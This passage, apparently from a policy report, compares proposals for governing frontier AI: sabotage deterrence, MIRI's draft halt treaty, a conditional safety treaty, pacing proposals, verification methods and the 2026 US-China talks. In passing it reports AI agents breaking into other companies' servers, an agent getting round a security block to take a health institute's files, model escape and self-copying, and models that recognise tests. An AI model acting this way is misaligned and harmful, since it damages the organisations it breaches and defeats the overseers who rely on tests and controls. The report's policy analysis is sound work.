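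Automated research could also speed up so quickly that rivals cannot identify it and react in time. MIRI considers this plausible, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM depends on progress at an intermediate speed, because a rival will notice too late if progress is too fast and has no reason to attack if progress is slow enough for it to keep up.

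### Dispersed computing and the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney mention that a builder expecting sabotage can protect itself by putting data centres underground or spreading training over many sites. They also describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would conceal and harden its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money away from research and reveals the builder's intentions to rivals. But a rival that sees a project being moved underground also has a reason to attack before construction ends.

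Retaliation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even the lower steps of the ladder could be very dangerous. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, but Russia might not. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry could choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

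Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr instead proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level, and make their societies and computing systems more resilient.

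That plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. The acceleration of 2026 makes a long transition look less likely, though it doesn't contradict the claim that no single threshold will signal the danger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and say their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI progress. Both plans could make war less likely by making countries less afraid of each other, but neither would stop a developer from taking a reckless risk with its own system.

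### Good security makes a project harder to judge

Security measures that prevent theft also keep out the foreign spies MAIM relies on, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues would not secure laboratories against superpowers. But OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security in 2026, so MAIM is becoming less able to rely on the lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja described.

Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not seek the highest level of security. With weaker security, rivals could see more and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need for missiles. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems, which would protect them from attack but give China less information about them.

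One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But for nonproliferation, the theft creates another copy to guard. The target also cannot know whether foreign spies want to assess its project or copy it.

### What the threat does about a race and an accident

In a *signatory race*, MAIM targets the signatory running the dangerous project, which chip controls and user screening mostly do not. It gives even a government that cares little about safety a reason to avoid full automation. It is likely to work best against a huge, visible project whose stated goal is dominance, and worst against several companies that each automate a little more of their research every month.

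A *developer accident* in an ordinary project would probably not trigger the threat. A foreign intelligence service watching OpenAI in July 2026 would have seen a company testing its models, and even OpenAI did not realise at first that the models were attacking Hugging Face. Sabotage would also come too late if a system had already copied itself elsewhere, because destroying the original data centre would not remove the copies. MAIM can reduce the risk of accidents only by deterring the runaway research in which Hendrycks and colleagues think the worst accidents would happen.

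The threat of sabotage could make some accidents worse, because a developer that feared an attack would have a reason to conceal an AI's escape. Covert tampering with a training run might also leave the owner with a model it could no longer trust, which Delaney lists as a possible aim of sabotage.

An accident could also look like an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the prospect of losing the project deters the builder either way. But Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its servers. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre during a standoff, Beijing could easily mistake a failed test for the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder.

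### From threats to inspections

Inspections would address many of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and, eventually, off-switches that states control jointly. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a way to delay a dangerous project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when the threat applies. Spying partly solves this problem, since a government that knows where a rival's largest data centres are can demand to inspect them without proof of what they are doing. The rival may refuse, but the government would learn little from a refusal, because an innocent company also has secrets to protect.

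If the rival agreed, the standoff would become much more like a treaty. Inspectors would need a limit to check against, so the governments would have to write down what each may build. A state that stayed within the limit would also want a promise that nobody would attack it, much like the pledge Mazarr proposes. Sabotage would remain as a punishment for breaking the agreement. MIRI notes that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar combination in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under MAIM, the threat comes first and may lead to an agreement.

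The limit would have to be something inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless or that a data centre's research has become fully automatic.

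MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. A rival could see a violation sooner and would have more time to respond without force. But governments would also have to give up some of the benefits of useful AI that MAIM lets them keep.

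## Treaties that limit what the signatories themselves may build

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, under which the United States and China would stop building more capable general-purpose AI and get other countries to stop too. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign, and they describe many of their numbers as best guesses, but readers can still use the numbers to check whether the parts of the plan fit together.

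MIRI's essay *The Coalition* explains how its plan differs from nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the inputs and outputs of AI development away from rogue actors. MIRI would also guard the inputs, but it would forbid everyone, including superpowers and large companies, from creating the dangerous output. Export controls would remain, mainly for use against countries outside the agreement.

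The essay compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. Governments accept huge costs in such alliances. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. But once Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, Churchill did not have to convince Stalin that Germany was dangerous. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence may look less clear, but expects it to become clearer with time.

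### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while adjusting a model's weights. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses the size of the training run as a substitute.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
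| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. About 30 had passed 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. The drafters chose a level at which they did not expect models to be dangerous, and left a margin in case training methods improved. In the middle band, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

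The chip rules cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to bring all such clusters into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

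A short calculation connects the two sets of limits. If a run needs *C* operations, and *n* chips each perform *f* operations a second but do useful work only a share *u* of the time, the run takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n f u}$$

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and the authors assume that half of this is useful.

| Cluster | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁷ |
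|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 months |

The draft treaty leaves small clusters alone because someone with 16 chips in a garage would need two years to reach the prohibited level. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could pass that level in an afternoon. Knowing where the chips are would do little to prevent this, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of what they do. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

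Better training methods would undermine both limits, just as they undermine export controls. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, on methods for spreading training over many sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Signatories would have to monitor some of this research and ban the rest, and could not fund, teach or publish what they had banned. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the chip limits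 useful.

### Inspection, enforcement and withdrawal

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement and act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could immediately tighten the limits for 30 days if waiting was too risky.

If someone produced credible evidence of a secret project, the council could call a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the consensus rule applies to these inspections too, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The veto matters most for undeclared sites, because declared ones would already be monitored. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a government cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although no government has ever requested one. Excluding the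 suspected country from the vote would fix the flaw in the draft.

The draft relies on each superpower's own spies to make up for the veto. It also lets a single member act without the council's approval. These "Protective Actions" start with sanctions and visa bans and can escalate to sabotage or military strikes on data centres. The council would review each action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A government whose inspection request was vetoed could therefore go straight to coercion, with less information than an inspection could have provided. It is very doubtful that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own soil.

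A country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still act against it afterwards. A government that leaves in order to race has little reason to comply with these terms. The proposal acknowledges this problem and mentions stronger options, such as off-switches that let each superpower shut down the other's chips.

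The paper leaves open exactly when the halt should end. It suggests several conditions, including years of proven success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the AI systems.

### A treaty that pauses development when tests find danger

A less drastic design lets development continue until someone finds an unacceptable risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and combined parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. Their treaty would apply to companies and governments, ideally including military projects, and would need both the United States and China to join.

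Oversight starts when a training run passes a set threshold of computation. Earlier proposals put the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to national AI safety institutes. Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies examine the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies must identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use.

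If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, its government must make the developer pause. The risk can come from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction. The same procedure, applied before release, therefore covers both the dangers that a nonproliferation regime targets and those it mostly misses.

The trigger for a pause is ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced" that a model is safe enough, but require a pause only when the institutes determine that it is not. An institute may be unable to reach either conclusion, and this could be the usual result for models that often recognise when they are being tested. A strict treaty would treat doubt as a reason to pause. Some proposals in the review do this by requiring developers to show that their models are safe. Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. The American goal for new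 reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

Governments would also have to trust one another's institutes. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so China would have to accept American findings about American models. In a close race, an institute would face heavy pressure at home to find no problems. Joint teams, such as the paired American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft, would reduce this problem but give each side a closer look at the other's technology.

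Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning, because once a developer has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which is much harder. Their case depends on whether tests can give a warning in time. If tests can, the conditional treaty would provide much of the safety of a halt and let useful development continue. The evidence from 2026 on models' awareness of being tested favours an earlier stop, unless the treaty's trigger depends on what a model can do rather than how well it behaves.

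### The pacing proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they left open when the tools should be used. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they turned to the government because many people in the industry think that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

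Amodei's outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is more specific but mainly domestic. It proposes laws that would require frontier companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators on their premises. The laws would also impose the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one, and would let the government block a risky training run. That power to block training comes close to what a treaty would need from each signatory, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

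Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies on 30 November. The Next Web described it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

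$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each word from eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would set the lowest perplexity allowed.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and reward it for finishing long tasks. The model might become much better at hacking or AI research while its perplexity stayed the same.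 This objection is strong enough to rule out using perplexity alone, but it could still be one of several measures.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Form | What limits development |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | United States, China and eventually all states | International, binding | Fixed limits on training, chips and research |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States, including the United States and China | International, binding | A finding of unacceptable risk |
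| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody yet | Request to one government for an international effort | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies in the United States | Domestic law | Government veto on training; waiting period |
| OpenAI's limits | Companies that agree | Voluntary | A measured level of ability |

Only the two treaties would bind a rival government, but the other measures could still help a country prepare for a treaty. A country that already had evaluators inside its AI companies would find it much easier to admit foreign inspectors later than one that had never inspected those companies.

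### What an inspector would have to know

An inspector enforcing a regime against misuse needs to know where the chips and weights are and who can use them. Under a treaty that limits development, the inspector also needs to know what the chips are used to train, by what methods, and what research led to those methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's account of its activities is true and that it omits no large activities. Six layers of evidence could help with both. One comes from security features inside the chips. Two come from devices attached to the chips, with one layer recording the data that passes between them and the other recording physical signs such as power use. The last three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence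 services. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

Inspectors could account for a data centre's computation much as nuclear inspectors account for the material at a fuel plant. They would add up the computation its chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and check whether the remainder is big enough to hide a violation. On the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Even if inspectors verified 95% of this work, the rest would be enough for a run above MIRI's limit. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an unverified 5% over a year would be enough for a run more than 150 times the limit. Inspectors therefore need nearly complete records of the largest sites.

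Inspectors could verify a record by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. This would require a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". A cruder method avoids most of the need for records. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. The data centre could still serve users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

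Research leaves far fewer traces. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, lists 28 ways to check on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. MIRI's draft leaves even clusters twice that size unmonitored, so much of the research it bans could take place on equipment it allows.

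Banned research would still be hard to turn into a powerful model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a large experiment needs chips that inspectors are likely to be watching. An unfamiliar method in the code for a declared training run would be evidence that someone did the research in secret. There are also few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development. Most would probably obey a law that threatened them with prison, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

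AI systems that can do research would weaken this reasoning. A secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, rather than scientists who might talk to the authorities. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The 2025 draft agreement concentrated on training because the models of the time did not seem able to do much to advance AI research on their own. Models now speed up frontier research considerably, so an agreement signed today would also have to control what existing models do. Inspectors would need to check what chips are doing even when they are not being used for training.

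| What the inspector must know | Possible now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, chip counts and cameras at known data centres | Finding small clusters; location checks that owners cannot defeat |
| What they are training | Resident inspectors; switching off chips whose work nobody can verify | Complete, trustworthy records that do not expose secrets |
| By what methods | Expert review of code that the developer submits | Automated review that neither developers nor models can fool |
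| With what research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and signed statements by staff | Detecting small experiments; monitoring models that do research |

Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the chip-based layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant work. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre and disconnect cables does not need a tamper-proof chip, but few governments would grant a rival such access today. For the next few years, verification depends more on how much intrusion governments will accept than on any single invention.

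### Military use and secret projects

A halt would require leaders to fear the technology at least as much as they fear each other, because their armed forces would have to give up systems they expect would win wars. Supporters of a halt can reply that the rival would give up the same systems, and that everyone could still use existing models and build specialised ones. This reply will not satisfy a general who thinks superintelligence would be controllable and decisive. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to change leaders' minds, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to accept risks of that size.

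To make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, the draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. But a military base is also the most likely place for a secret project, and the authors admit that spies may not be able to see inside one. They rely partly on whistleblowers, who would get protection and asylum for themselves and their families. This could work against a project with hundreds of staff, but a small team that used AI systems for most of its research would be much less likely to be exposed by one of its members.

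The harm a signatory could do by cheating depends on how many chips it could hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would exceed the prohibited level of training compute in 12 days, but a training run a thousand times larger would take it 32 years. With today's methods, a signatory could therefore break the rules in secret but could hardly build a much stronger model. Better methods would shrink that margin, so the chip limits would work only as long as the ban on research held.

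A government could cheat faster by openly expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres for forbidden training. The authors accept this danger because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They estimate that if countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for an attempt. That would give other countries far more time to respond, but everyone who uses AI would lose a great deal.

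### Countries that stay outside

If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In a separate essay, MIRI responds to this problem by proposing rewards for countries that join and penalties for those that don't. Members would get access to supervised computing power and help with costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members might refuse to import their AI services.

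Keeping chips from countries outside the agreement should work fairly well, because the United States, China and their allies control nearly every stage of advanced production, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Knowledge is harder to contain, because a few leading researchers could take theirs to a country outside the agreement. MIRI therefore wants the ban to apply to them abroad, under threat of arrest. It also proposes offering them paid positions in safer fields, much as Western governments employed Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. If outsiders kept improving their methods, they might eventually overcome their lack of chips, though MIRI expects this to take many years.

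Nonproliferation has a clearer purpose when members also limit themselves than when they restrict only outsiders. If some countries agreed to stop, export controls would keep the others from overtaking them. But members could also use the controls to preserve their economic lead. A poor country would have reason to ask whether the rich members were trying to prevent a catastrophe or hold back a competitor, and the main evidence of their good faith would be whether they provided the computing power they had promised.

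### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips, questions scientists and bans publications. They answer that the current course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. Narrow powers, multilateral oversight and openness would limit abuse of the agreement. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and controllable. Someone who expects slower progress would have to accept guaranteed surveillance in return for protection from a distant danger.

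The draft's rules make the concentration of power worse than necessary. Two governments could amend the agreement for every member, because an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees on it. Other countries may only make recommendations, and they could face military action under rules they never accepted. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can act quickly. The draft could keep that speed for technical limits and still require a wider vote to extend the agreement to new fields of research or new penalties.

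Verification methods differ in how easily governments could misuse them. Whistleblower channels carry little risk, according to Scher's 2026 paper, while software that monitors researchers' computers could help a government suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Automatic checks that reveal only possible violations would expose less information than having a foreign official read every file. But someone would have to make sure that nobody secretly expanded what the software looks for.

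### The models already in circulation

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would leave existing open-weight models in use. The draft prohibits only modifications that take more than 10²³ operations. A criminal gang could therefore train a released model for a week on 16 H100s without passing even the level at which monitoring starts. That much training may be enough to remove safeguards or specialise the model for fraud.

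Publicly available models become more capable the longer governments wait, so a halt that began in late 2026 would start with much more dangerous models in public hands than one that began in 2025. Even a perfectly verified halt would therefore need user screening and the defences that Toner proposes. The halt would also prevent developers from publishing much stronger models, which would give defenders a long adaptation buffer, though without better AI models to help them use it.

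### What the treaties would do in each case

MIRI's draft limits how much worse the threat of an *outsider attack* can become, but does not reduce it below today's level. The conditional treaty could stop a new model, including an open one, because of the risk of misuse if the model's training passed the threshold. Both treaties need separate defences against models that attackers already have.

An *outsider release* would be less dangerous after a halt, because the agent could be no more capable than models that already exist. Monitoring would also make it hard for the agent to run many copies of itself in large data centres. The agent could still use small clusters or ordinary servers, and no treaty would stop someone from attempting such a release with weights they had already downloaded.

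The treaties reduce the risk of a *developer accident* mainly by addressing systems that nobody has built yet. MIRI's draft would bar developers from training the much stronger models whose escape would be hardest to stop. But it would let companies keep running the models that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026, so the draft also needs rules for isolating and monitoring current models. The conditional treaty would bring in auditors during development, months before a review at release, though they might not recognise the danger.

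MIRI's draft would end a *signatory race* if both superpowers could verify the limits and were willing to enforce them on themselves. The conditional treaty would let them race until an institute ordered a pause, which is when they would be most tempted to ignore its findings. Amodei's waiting period would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to catch up. OpenAI's limits would restrain a race only among companies that joined, and only while they trusted each other's measurements.

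## Whether an agreement on misuse can be widened: the US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China began talks about AI risks in 2026 but negotiated no limits on AI development. The American side first described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. By the autumn, the talks also covered accidents with the two countries' own models. Some people who want stricter rules hope such talks can lead to them, and the year's events are a first test of that hope.

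### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into it and spread them around the world, as Lawder reported, and he thought China was willing to talk only because it was behind. Five days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but he did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

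Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade with the United States, held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks in New York. The previous official AI talks had taken place in Geneva in May 2024. The state broadcaster CCTV News quoted the Chinese commerce ministry's account in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

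After the Washington summit a few days later, each government published its own statement. Both statements provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The Chinese statement still calls it AI.

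China's foreign ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that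 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention this understanding. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. According to the same report, Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, agricultural products and energy. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they are a general appeal and do not record an agreement about military operations.

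As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised November session took place, or published any result from it. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without telling the public, or they may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said that the summit there would itself advance the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

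| Step | Who has confirmed it | What it could do about a signatory's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors (May) | United States | Nothing directly |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Both | Let officials discuss failures at their own developers |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both | Carry a warning after an accident |
| Exchange of methods for testing before release (November) | United States, as something it expected | Improve tests that developers already run |
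| A human involved in every major military operation (November) | United States | Restrict how armed forces use AI |

China has not publicly confirmed the only step aimed purely at misuse. Both steps that the two governments put in writing cover more than misuse.

### How far the new steps go

The incident channel matters most for a developer accident. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, understood that the channel was already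 working in early October, according to CCTV News's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the usefulness of a warning depends on when the duty to warn begins. If the channel had existed in July 2026, and the rules had required a warning within 24 hours of a developer discovering that its model was responsible, Beijing would have heard by 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack to its models. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. A duty that began at the first sign of trouble would have produced a warning in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet. But it would also produce many alerts about problems that came to nothing, and officials might stop paying attention to the alerts.

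The channel also connects only two governments. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data found a way round a security block and took internal files from a government health institute. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, CCTV News reported. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. The nuclear convention on early notification, by contrast, requires a government to warn any country that radiation from an accident might reach.

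An exchange of testing methods could help with misalignment as well as misuse, if the testers compare how models behave and not only what they can do. Chinese and American testers both struggle with models that recognise when they are being tested, and each side could explain how it tries to solve this problem without giving the other a weapon. Bessent did not suggest that a model that failed a test should be kept off the market in either country.

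The understanding on military decisions is broader than its predecessor of November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still permit incidents like one in the American navy, described by CCTV News and first reported by CNN, in which an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the intelligence again and found that the analyst had written it with AI. Humans were involved throughout and nearly acted on the mistake before one of them caught it, so a rule that merely requires a human to be present would have changed nothing.

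None of these steps limits development. If all five took effect, a company in either country could still train a model of any size, keep it for internal use and use it to develop its successor. The race between the signatories would continue, and neither government has claimed otherwise. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

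### The case for starting with misuse

People who hope for a wider agreement expect it to develop in three steps. First, the two governments can agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, because both want that. Officials and technical experts then have to meet regularly and build institutions to carry out the agreement. Later, those people and institutions can negotiate and check rules about the two countries' own AI.

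*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sets out a plan of this kind. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments would next address malfunctions of frontier models, with a joint working group on test methods and incident reports. For emergencies, they could start by naming contacts in the relevant agencies and gradually develop these into a proper crisis system. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, likewise wants small, separate steps that build trust through practice, because ambitious agreements are hard to reach at the outset.

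Before the September talks, Bessent again proposed guardrails to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The Center for American Progress suggested, as a hopeful reading, that this could be an indirect way to approach the problem of loss of control.

Researchers at MIRI value early nonproliferation agreements because they preserve later options, including a halt. Published weights stay in circulation, and a halt would have to bind every new owner of a very large cluster. By this reasoning, an early agreement is worth having if it slows the spread of weights and clusters, even if it never leads to anything further.

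### Testing the three links

The United States and China do share the interest behind the first link. Most of the best models come from American or Chinese companies, so the two governments could do a lot together. Kyle Chan, writing in the Brookings collection, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal refused by one country's models turns to the other's. Common limits on what models will help with would make that harder. Chan also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse their models.

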